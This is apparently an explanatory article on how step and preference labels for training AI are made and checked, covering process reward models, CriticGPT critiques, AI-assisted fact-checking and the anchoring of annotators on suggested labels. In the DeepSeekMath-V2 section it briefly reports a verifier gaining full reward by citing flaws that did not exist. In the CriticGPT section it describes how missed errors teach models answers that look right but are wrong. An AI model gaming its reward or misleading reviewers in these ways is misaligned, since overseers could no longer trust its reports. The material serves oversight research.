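*Math-Shepherd* (2023) uses no human step labels. It defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. A model called the completer continues the solution N times from the end of the step, and a computer compares each final answer with the known one. The "soft" label is the proportion of continuations that end correctly. The "hard" label is 1 if any of them does, and 0 otherwise. Other papers call this method Monte Carlo estimation.

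Consider the van again, with eight continuations from the false statement that it covers 60 km. Three end with 24 km/h. In the other five, the completer also calculates 24 km/h at first, but corrects the distance to 120 km because 24 km/h is slower than either leg of the journey. These five end with the correct answer, 48 km/h, so the wrong step gets a soft label of 5/8, or 0.625, and a hard label of "correct".

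Correct steps can also be scored too low. Step 2 is right, but it scores zero if all eight continuations go on to average the two speeds and answer 50 km/h. The label depends on what the completer does next as well as on whether the step is correct.

More continuations don't necessarily improve the hard label. If the completer repairs an error 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9^N, which rises from 34% with four continuations to 57% with eight. If it succeeds 60% of the time from a correct step, the chance rises only from 97% to almost 100%. In this case, doubling the number of continuations mostly adds false positives.

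*Math-Shepherd* reports this pattern. Its researchers labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with four continuations but less accurate with more. The sample is small, giving a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the problems were easy. When the researchers removed the tested questions from the completer's training data, the soft labels moved noticeably further from the human ones, so labels for new problems may be worse.

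The labels were still useful. A PRM trained on them picked a correct solution from 256 DeepSeek-67B candidates for 47.0% of MATH test problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. It also did better than a PRM trained on PRM800K, but the automatically labelled dataset was four times as large and its solutions came from models more like the ones under test. *Math-Shepherd* acknowledges both differences and leaves a full comparison of human and automatic labels to later work.

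### Simulated, model and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, made that comparison in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained PRMs on simulated labels, labels from an LLM judge that read each step, and the human labels in PRM800K. They tested each PRM on best-of-8, where it chooses one of eight solutions and only the final answer counts, and on ProcessBench, where it must find the first wrong step or report that there isn't one. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM can't do well by approving everything.

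| Source of labels | Training samples | Best-of-8, average accuracy | ProcessBench, average F1 | F1 on GSM8K (easy) | F1 on Omni-MATH (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The two tests rank the three sources in opposite orders. The best-of-8 differences are small, and none of the PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. On ProcessBench, human labels have a clear advantage despite the smaller dataset, except on GSM8K, where simulated labels do best. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on simulated labels passed only 54.4% of the error-free solutions, compared with 86.3% for the one trained on human labels. One would expect this if the completer often failed on hard problems and so marked good steps as bad.

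Simulation and the LLM judge labelled the same solutions, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. People labelled different solutions, many of which OpenAI had chosen for their convincing errors. Some of the advantage of the human labels may therefore come from the choice of solutions rather than from human judgment.

A PRM can score higher on best-of-8 by ignoring bad reasoning. The Qwen team manually checked solutions with correct answers and found a wrong step in a substantial share of them, a share that grew with problem difficulty. ProcessBench includes 259 such flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 28.2% of them, compared with 1.2% for one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s data. Human step labels help considerably here, though PRM800K's bias toward solutions with wrong answers may be one reason the 28.2% figure isn't higher.

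To fix this, the team kept a solution only when simulation and the LLM judge agreed on where the error was. This retained about 40% of the 860,000 samples. Training on them gave much better error detection than training on all the simulated labels, and about the same as training on all the judge labels. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger version of this filtered dataset reached an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 from training on PRM800K.

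Filtering by agreement works because the two methods often fail for different reasons. A judge that reads the false distance in step 3 may reject the step even if later continuations correct the error. But the filter keeps any error that both methods miss and discards samples on which they disagree, which probably include many difficult ones.

### Correcting the automatic labels

One alternative is to require more successful continuations before accepting a step, but when the Qwen team did this, its PRMs got worse on both tests. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows, under its model of label noise, that positive labels based on few successes are the least reliable. This is compatible with the Qwen result because a higher threshold turns a doubtful "correct" into a definite "incorrect", which is often wrong too. The 2026 paper instead uses the scores to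 judge which solutions have the more reliable labels.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) use an LLM judge to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step under examination. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the van example, all five successes would become failures, and the false distance would score zero.

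Ordinary hard labels from seven completers were only 61% to 67% accurate when tested against PRM800K's human labels. *Math-Shepherd*'s labels were 86% accurate, but on easier problems. A stronger completer did not reliably help, as a general 32-billion-parameter model gave less accurate labels than a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. Using a 7-billion-parameter judge to remove the repaired errors raised accuracy to between 67% and 69%.

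Xie and colleagues then trained a PRM on the corrected labels, replaced any label that differed sharply from the PRM's score, and repeated the process. ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after the correction and 57.4 after the repeated training. The argument for the last stage is that little noise remains, so a strong disagreement probably means the label is wrong. About three in ten labels still differed from human judgement, which casts doubt on that argument, but the ProcessBench improvement suggests that the replacements helped overall.

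Results from other tasks depend heavily on what a "correct" step means. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers corrected 46 of the 450 step labels they inspected for a code-testing task (about 10%). They were reviewing existing labels rather than labelling from scratch, so anchoring could have lowered the number of corrections. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that search for documents before answering. Its research team agreed with an LLM's step labels 84% of the time. In a separate comparison with a frontier model's labels, kappa was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information".

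### From steps to whole proofs

Proofs take people longer to label, and often there is no final answer to check. Annotating and reviewing *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step labels on difficult mathematics, took more than 500 hours, even though annotators could consult official solutions. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives annotators a model's error analyses and its predictions of the first wrong step, with instructions not to trust them by default.

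DeepSeek moved from human labels to model-assisted labels and then to automatic ones. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts first scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a verifier to predict those scores. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. Experts therefore also rated the verifier's written analyses, and the team used those ratings to train a second model that checks whether the reported flaws exist.

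When newer proofs became harder to label, the team generated several analyses of each to point experts to possible faults. It then automated this stage as well. The verifier analyses a proof repeatedly, and the second model checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the second model confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets full marks. The team sends the remaining proofs to experts or drops them from the dataset.

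This procedure completely replaced human annotation in the last two training rounds. Shao and colleagues report that quality checks showed good alignment with expert judgement, but give no agreement rate alongside that statement.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) gives figures for a similar system, in which a language model checks each proof eight times and accepts only those in which it never finds an error. People checked a sample of 600 proofs and agreed with the model's labels 85.9% of the time, after weighting. They rejected 8.7% of the proofs it had accepted, and accepted 18.1% of those it had rejected. Among proofs that passed exactly seven of the eight checks, which the rule rejects, people accepted 68.4%. These make up only 7.8% of all the proofs, so having people review them would recover many good proofs with a modest amount of extra work.

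## CriticGPT: giving reviewers a model's critique

Before DeepSeek gave its experts fault-finding analyses, OpenAI had tried the same kind of help on computer code. Its 2024 model, CriticGPT, wrote critiques for the people who label ChatGPT's answers.

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT writes a function that checks whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`. The function correctly refuses `/home/diary.txt`, but it would also open `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`, because that path starts with the same eight characters. A reviewer who misses this rates the tidy code highly, the reward model learns to score such checks highly, and RLHF makes them more common. When reviewers keep missing the same kind of error, training rewards answers that look right but are wrong.

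### Something to check

CriticGPT quotes the line that checks the path and explains that a folder with a similar name would get past it. The reviewer can test this claim in a minute, because confirming a fault is usually much quicker than finding it. If a model only suggested a label, such as 2 out of 7, a reviewer who doubted it would have to check the whole answer.

The advantage shrinks when a critique's claims are hard to check. Refuting a false comment about an obscure software library can take longer than reading the code. A critique can also miss errors, and a reviewer who checks only its comments may approve the rest of the answer without reading it.

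A model that gets the label wrong may still write a useful critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critic models still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

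To train a critic, OpenAI needed people to judge critiques, which is hard if they don't know what is wrong with the code. So it had contractors plant the errors. A contractor took an answer from ChatGPT's training data, edited in a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. For example, a contractor might change code that makes a list of n separate lists so that it makes n references to the same list, and editing one then changes them all.

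The contractors also ran a model critic on the altered code and were asked to make sure it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler. As in PRM800K, labelling focused on errors that the current model was likely to miss.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, contained nitpicks, or described a problem that didn't exist, and they also gave it an overall score. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

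Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code came straight from ChatGPT. They agreed noticeably more when the code had a planted bug and they were given a description of it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, as judged by GPT-4 rather than people. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier comparisons on that code produced a worse reward model.

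### Thoroughness and invented problems

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include a false one. OpenAI used a search procedure to control this trade-off. It forces the critic to begin a comment by quoting some of the code, samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward-model scores, and forces another quotation from each. Four rounds produce 28 critiques, four in the first round and eight in each of the others. The procedure then picks the critique with the highest value of

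reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. The developer can therefore make critiques more thorough by raising the bonus, without retraining the critic, but this also produces more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help annotators most.

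OpenAI's later work on code review, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), gives one way to think about the choice. It defines a comment's value as the probability that the comment is correct times what it would save, minus the effort of checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. A comment with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 36 − 10 − 8 = 18 minutes. With a 30% chance, it is worth 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the developer would be better off without it.

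Trębacz and colleagues gave up some thoroughness in their deployed reviewer to keep false alarms down, because developers ignore a tool that wastes their time. For automated checks used in training, they prefer thoroughness and accept more false alarms. A critic for human labellers falls between these cases, because its comments affect training data but a person still has to read every one.

More information can ease the trade-off between catching problems and raising false alarms. When the team let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run the code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the proposed change.

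### People, critics and teams

OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training labels. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and look things up. In the assisted condition, the form came filled in with CriticGPT's critique, which contractors could edit, cut or extend. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own.

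In a test on planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by other contractors more than 80% of the time, without knowing who had written them. CriticGPT also caught many more of the bugs than the human reviewers did, as did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The test favoured CriticGPT, since most of its training data contained planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' poorer results mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs.

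The second test used natural bugs, which were errors in ChatGPT's code that an earlier reviewer had noticed and described. These were easier for people to find and less severe. Compared with critiques by unassisted people, contractors preferred CriticGPT's 62.8% of the time and assisted people's 60.4% of the time. McAleese and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons, but their intervals are about as wide as 450 independent comparisons would produce. Converted to the usual 95% level, the intervals run from about 58% to 67% for CriticGPT and 56% to 65% for assisted people.

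OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes the second result as assisted people outperforming unassisted ones 60% of the time. This is how often other contractors preferred the assisted person's critique, so 50% would mean no difference. It doesn't measure how many more bugs assisted people found.

Teams of a person and CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT alone. The person mostly helped by removing false or trivial comments. People alone invented the fewest problems, CriticGPT alone invented many more, and teams fell in between. At a given level of comprehensiveness, teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

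OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

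The 24% comes from answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques make reviewers four times as good at finding errors. Some of the difference is due to the critic picking out worse answers, which would be useful for routing even if nobody read the critique. Some may also be due to reviewers accepting false criticisms.

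A less publicised experiment measured the accuracy of the labels directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. The critic was an early version without the search procedure, and the researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs but only one critique per solution. Even so, annotators also pick the better of two answers when they label preference pairs, and the better critiques seen on other tests did not lead to better choices here.

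### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Label accuracy is easier to measure in fact checking, because researchers can compare each rating with a gold label. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority judgment became the gold label.

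The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained how they bore on each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers sampled it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining samples that matched that verdict. For example, if 40 samples remained and 24 had the verdict "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.6.

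The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average rating from 475 online participants. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the participants was right 71.3% of the time. Using human votes on those sentences and AI verdicts on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a small gain of about 30 correct labels among 1,918. This may slightly overstate the benefit, since the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences.

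Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of help with new groups of participants, about 72 per condition. These are the average accuracies on the 280 doubtful sentences for some of the conditions:

| What participants saw | All sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
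| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% figure follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy. It means the full explanation and verdict made people much worse at judging sentences the AI had got wrong. Adding the AI's confidence didn't prevent this over-reliance, and a verdict with a confidence score but no explanation also caused it. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on these sentences, but not significantly.

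Selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. They let participants benefit from the AI's search without being told its conclusion. But the result is fragile. Its p-value was 0.023, and if none of the nine forms of help had worked, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one p-value this low, assuming the tests were independent. One figure also gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% rather than 67.3%, which would cut the gain from six points to four, though 67.3% fits the breakdown better.

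In a follow-up, more participants rated the doubtful sentences using quotations. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of these sentences, which raised the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice may explain some of this rise. In the next round, with practised participants, the combined system was right on 90.3% of all sentences when participants had no help and 90.5% when they had quotations. Showing participants the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced their individual accuracy on doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

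The evidence that verdicts mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them. Participants over-relied on the full explanation whether or not they could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for accurate work. Quotations gave no significant benefit when the bonus was offered.

CriticGPT's comments give reviewers both evidence to check, such as the quoted code, and conclusions, such as the remark that the code is insecure. The fact-checking study suggests separating the two where possible, but code may be different because a reviewer can often run it to test the criticism.

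### Later tests of assistance

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested assistance and routing on 1,886 questions from nine datasets, covering expert knowledge, long documents, factual questions and deception. They used GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants. With one dataset excluded because it was too easy for the model, GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of participants. Routing by confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

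People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have gained nearly nine points. The model's confidence was a poor way to identify these questions, and on the deception datasets it separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. People were also a weaker backup than in the DeepMind study. On a test set of 122 low-confidence questions, they were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%.

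Xu and colleagues then showed participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy on these 122 questions rose to 38.3%. The help added 17.4 points when the model's answer was right, but only 5.3 points, which was not significant, when it was wrong. Participants mostly got better at accepting correct answers, which adds little to what the model can do alone. They were not experts and saw suggested answers rather than critiques, so specialists checking specific objections might do better.

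In another condition, the model split each question into subtasks and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped on questions that divided naturally, such as those about long texts, but not on questions about deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening, so nobody considered whether the AI was deceiving its user.

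Simply giving people access to a good model is also a hard baseline to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which more structured assistance had no overall advantage over letting people consult a model. The second study recruited more committed participants and let them search the web freely, so a lack of time or information is less likely to explain the result.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) is more encouraging. People first judged a model's answers by writing critiques of them, then judged critiques the same way. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance examination, the Qwen2.5-7B model answered 46.09% correctly. People reached 53.12% when they critiqued its answers and 56.25% when they critiqued its critiques. On an English test, critiquing critiques also took less time than answering the questions directly,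 15 minutes instead of 22.

These comparisons are between people and the model's output from the previous stage, so the people had more material to work with than the model did. The mathematics percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 128, which suggests that the test had only 128 questions. If so, the first seven-point gain amounts to nine answers.

### From assisted labels to trained models

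McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs produces better labels and that better labels train better models. The contest-code experiment gives some reason to doubt the first assumption, and they did not test the second. They say the ideal experiment would collect labels with and without critiques, run RLHF on each set, and compare the code the resulting models write. Finding the best balance between thoroughness and false alarms would require a separate round of collection and training for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

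Critiques could even make the trained model worse, because showing every reviewer critiques from the same model can introduce the same mistake throughout the labels. If CriticGPT regularly flags a harmless programming style as a problem and reviewers regularly agree, the reward model will learn to penalise that style. Agreement between reviewers would also rise, so the usual quality checks could make the labels look better.

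A cheaper experiment could train only reward models. Developers could assign the same answers at random to reviewers with and without critiques, train one reward model on each set of labels, and test both on answers whose correctness is known. This would show whether the benefit of the critiques persists after training on noisy labels, but not what happens when a language model learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

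In 2024, OpenAI announced that it had begun work on bringing CriticGPT-like models into its labelling pipeline. Eighteen months later, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice." They report that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments, which shows that people often found the comments useful. They describe using automated checks to train code-writing models, but don't compare these models with ones trained on labels from people who had a model's help.

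## What happens when annotators see a suggested label

Many annotation tools fill in a label without a critique, and the annotator accepts or changes it. Unlike in the fact-checking study, there is often no separate gold label. The approved label then becomes the reference for testing models, so anchoring affects the test as well as the labels.

### An experiment with ambiguous labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how suggested labels affected 410 crowdworkers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, the crowdworkers read excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination and ticked any of 20 labels that applied, such as "Employers" or "Basing decisions on data". The task was deliberately ambiguous. If a speaker says her church handed out masks, the annotator might tick "Civic Organizations",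 "Incentives" or both.

Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, one as a list under the excerpt, one as the same list marked as coming from AI, and one already highlighted in the form. The researchers repeated the plain-list test with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and also with conversations from Boston that had their own set of labels.

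Annotators took longer when they saw suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 66 with highlighted labels and about 78 with either GPT-4 list. Annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the extra time.

The annotators did feel more confident and reported understanding the task better. Their failure rate on test questions did not change significantly, but these questions were easy, chosen because nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed on the answers. The questions could show whether annotators were paying attention, but not whether they had improved on difficult cases.

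Suggestions greatly changed which labels annotators chose. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without seeing them as suggestions, and between 81% and 87% with suggestions, depending on how the suggestions were presented. The share chosen by all five annotators rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. The label "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 with the plain list, so a researcher studying why people got vaccinated could have drawn a different conclusion from the same conversations.

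### How suggestions inflate a model's score

Schroeder and colleagues then compared the same model answers with both sets of human labels. They used F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

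A simpler example shows how this happens. Suppose a model agrees with independent annotators on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Annotators who see its answers adopt them in half of the 30 cases where they would have differed, so 15 labels change and measured agreement rises to 85%. In general,

measured agreement = a + p(1 − a),

where a is the agreement with independent annotators and p is the share of would-be disagreements in which people adopt the suggestion. This assumes that a suggestion never puts anyone off an answer they would have given anyway. Applied to the majority labels in the experiment, the formula gives a p of between 0.68 and 0.78.

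Circular evaluation of this kind can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model agrees with independent annotators on 75 of the 100 questions, and its disagreements are unrelated to the first model's. Of the 15 labels that changed, it would have matched about 11 before the change but matches only about 4 after it. Its score falls to 67.5%, while the first model scores 85% despite being further from the annotators' own judgement.

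Testing a different model from the one that made the suggestions may not remove the bias. Llama's average F1 was 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and 0.44 against people's labels, so if suggestions moved people's labels closer to GPT-4's, Llama's score would probably rise too.

Agreement between annotators rises for the same reason. If two people independently match the model on 70% of the questions, they agree with each other 58% of the time. If suggestions raise each person's match to 85%, they agree 74.5% of the time. With evenly split labels, kappa rises from 0.16 to 0.49, because it does not correct for both people seeing the same suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that studies may overestimate the quality of assisted labels for this reason when they measure it by agreement.

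This problem affects one result in *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), which reports three studies of annotation at Meta. In one study, 17 researchers read annotators' answers alongside an LLM judge's grades and said whether they agreed with the grades. They accepted all four grades for 79.55% of the answers. If seeing the grades led them to accept half of the sets they would otherwise have changed, independent agreement would be only 59%. The share they accepted for this reason is unknown because no group graded the answers without seeing the judge's grades.

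### When suggestions help

People may also adopt a suggestion because it is right. If the model was right on nine of the 15 labels that changed in the example, its suggestions corrected nine labels and introduced six errors, a net gain of three correct labels. If it was right on only six, the result was a net loss of three. Measured agreement is 85% in both cases, so it can't show whether the suggestions improved the data.

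Schroeder and colleagues compared assisted labels with those of unassisted crowdworkers, so their results are ambiguous in the same way. With 20 boxes to consider, unassisted people may well have overlooked labels that they would have accepted on reflection. The experiment shows that suggestions changed the labels and raised the models' scores, but not that the assisted labels were worse.

Another MILO study measured accuracy against a better reference, labels that auditors had given the comments before the experiment. Wang and colleagues had 46 professional annotators classify comments on social media posts, half of them with a model's labels already selected and its confidence shown. Suggestions reduced the average time per comment by 12%, or about three seconds, and accuracy was almost unchanged, at 96.5% compared with 96.3%.

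The overall change in accuracy was small, but the changes for individual labels were larger. With suggestions, annotators found 67% of the comments that asked a meaningful question, up from 46%. But when they called a comment informative or insightful, they were right only 40% of the time, down from 62.5%. Judging from the published figures, each label applied to only a few dozen comments, so these changes are much less certain than the overall result.

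The result at Meta may have been better partly because the model there was trained on human labels for the same task, while GPT-4 was only prompted with instructions, so the Meta model's suggestions would more often have matched what the annotators already thought. Wang and colleagues also argue that professionals are less inclined than crowdworkers to accept suggestions blindly, since their annotators spent longer on comments where they disagreed with the model. This is weak evidence, because difficult comments would take longer and cause more disagreement even if nobody examined the suggestions closely.

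Help with writing was less successful. In the remaining MILO study, two groups of ten annotators answered 714 questions about images. The group that could ask a model for a draft took 23.4% longer and wrote answers that were 39% longer. Auditors, who did not know which group had written each answer, judged the assisted answer more helpful in 26.0% of pairs and the unassisted one in 22.9%. With 714 pairs, a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. On questions about recognising objects, they judged the unassisted answer more honest in 30.4% of pairs and the assisted one in 6.5%. Annotators had instructions not to copy the drafts, but some of their answers still included details the model had invented.

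The more recent *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more favourable result for reviews of court rulings against people who have not responded to a lawsuit. Unassisted reviewers were less accurate than the AI assistant on every requirement they checked, but reviewers who had its help were more accurate than the assistant alone on most requirements. Assisted reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and correct advice improved accuracy more than wrong advice reduced it.

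Models can also find labels that people have missed. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo relabelled short sentences in 11 languages according to what they imply about the speaker, such as being an adult or a vegetarian. The labels that annotators had originally given were usually right, with precision above 90% for eight of the nine labels, but annotators had often found only about half of the sentences to which a label applied. For example, they had missed the vegetarian implication of an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", but a model caught it.

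The rate of missed labels was probably lower in the whole collection, because Gao and colleagues measured it on a sample that deliberately included many sentences on which a model and the original annotators disagreed. They had also revised the labelling rules after the original annotation, so some of the "missed" labels may have been reasonable omissions under the old rules.

### Ways to limit anchoring

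*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them judge how reliable the system is. Some have been tested in experiments, while others are used or recommended without a direct test.

| Remedy | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model's answer only after the person's first judgement | Used by Gao and colleagues, tested elsewhere | Earlier experiments cited by Jain and colleagues found that it can reduce over-reliance |
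| Leave some items unassisted | Tested as a way to measure the effect | Control groups reveal how far suggestions change labels |
| Plant wrong suggestions | Tested by Beck and colleagues | Measures how many errors people catch, but early errors did not make them more careful |
| Let experts make the final decisions | Used by Gao and colleagues, not tested against an alternative | No direct comparison with crowdworkers |
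| Say that suggestions come from AI | Tested by Schroeder and colleagues | Annotators still adopted most of them |
| Add warnings or small obstacles to accepting | Advised by Wang and colleagues | Not tested in the MILO studies |
| Show alternative labels or the model's confidence | Advised by Schroeder and colleagues | In fact checking, confidence scores did not prevent over-reliance |

Asking annotators for a first judgement has the most direct rationale, because they cannot anchor on an answer they have not seen. It also gives the developer labels from both before and after the suggestion, so the 70% and the 85% in the example would both be recorded. However, annotators have to do all the work of labelling before getting any help, so this method may catch missed labels but is unlikely to save time.

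Reviewing labels after annotation can also pull them towards the model's output. At Duolingo, one annotator per language relabelled the sentences without seeing the model's output. A senior expert then checked a random sample, along with selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. If an expert reviews only disagreements over yes-or-no labels, every correction moves the data closer to the model. In the example, siding with the model on 10 of the 30 disagreements would raise agreement from 70% to 80%, while any errors that the annotator and the model shared would remain. Random checks can catch some of these shared errors. Gao and colleagues kept the annotator's label in unclear cases, which limits the shift towards the model.

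They also note that the way they chose the sentences may be circular, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disagreements with the old labels determined much of the sample and the same model was later among those tested on it. They therefore advise caution in interpreting its scores.

Leaving a random sample of items unassisted would take less work than asking for a first judgement on every item. With 200 items, the developer could estimate an independent agreement rate of 70% to within about six points, enough to show that a figure of 85% was inflated. The sample would not prevent anchoring on the other items, but it would let the developer test models on labels that the suggestions had not influenced.

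Beck and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on planted errors. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They told the workers that the figures came from AI, but they had prepared the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

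Neither seeing three errors at the start nor the chance of a bonus for accuracy significantly affected how people judged the next seven figures. Participants had to notice the early errors for themselves, so telling people when they have missed one might work better. Real suggestions are usually wrong much less often than four times in seven, and people may be less alert when errors are rare.

Making suggestions more work to reject had a small effect. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one rejected fewer figures than those who did not. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, although this difference disappeared in the regression analysis. *Bias in the Loop* presents the extra work mainly as a source of over-reliance, but it did not reduce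 overall accuracy.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. People who had reported more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, so it is weak evidence for recruiting only sceptics.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers may be particularly susceptible to suggested labels, and that specialists, or people with ties to the community they are studying, might be readier to reject them. The emissions study gives some indirect support for the point about specialists. Participants corrected 82% of figures with mistyped digits, but only 31% of those that were wrong under the task's definitions. Someone who knew the definitions well would presumably have caught more of the second kind.

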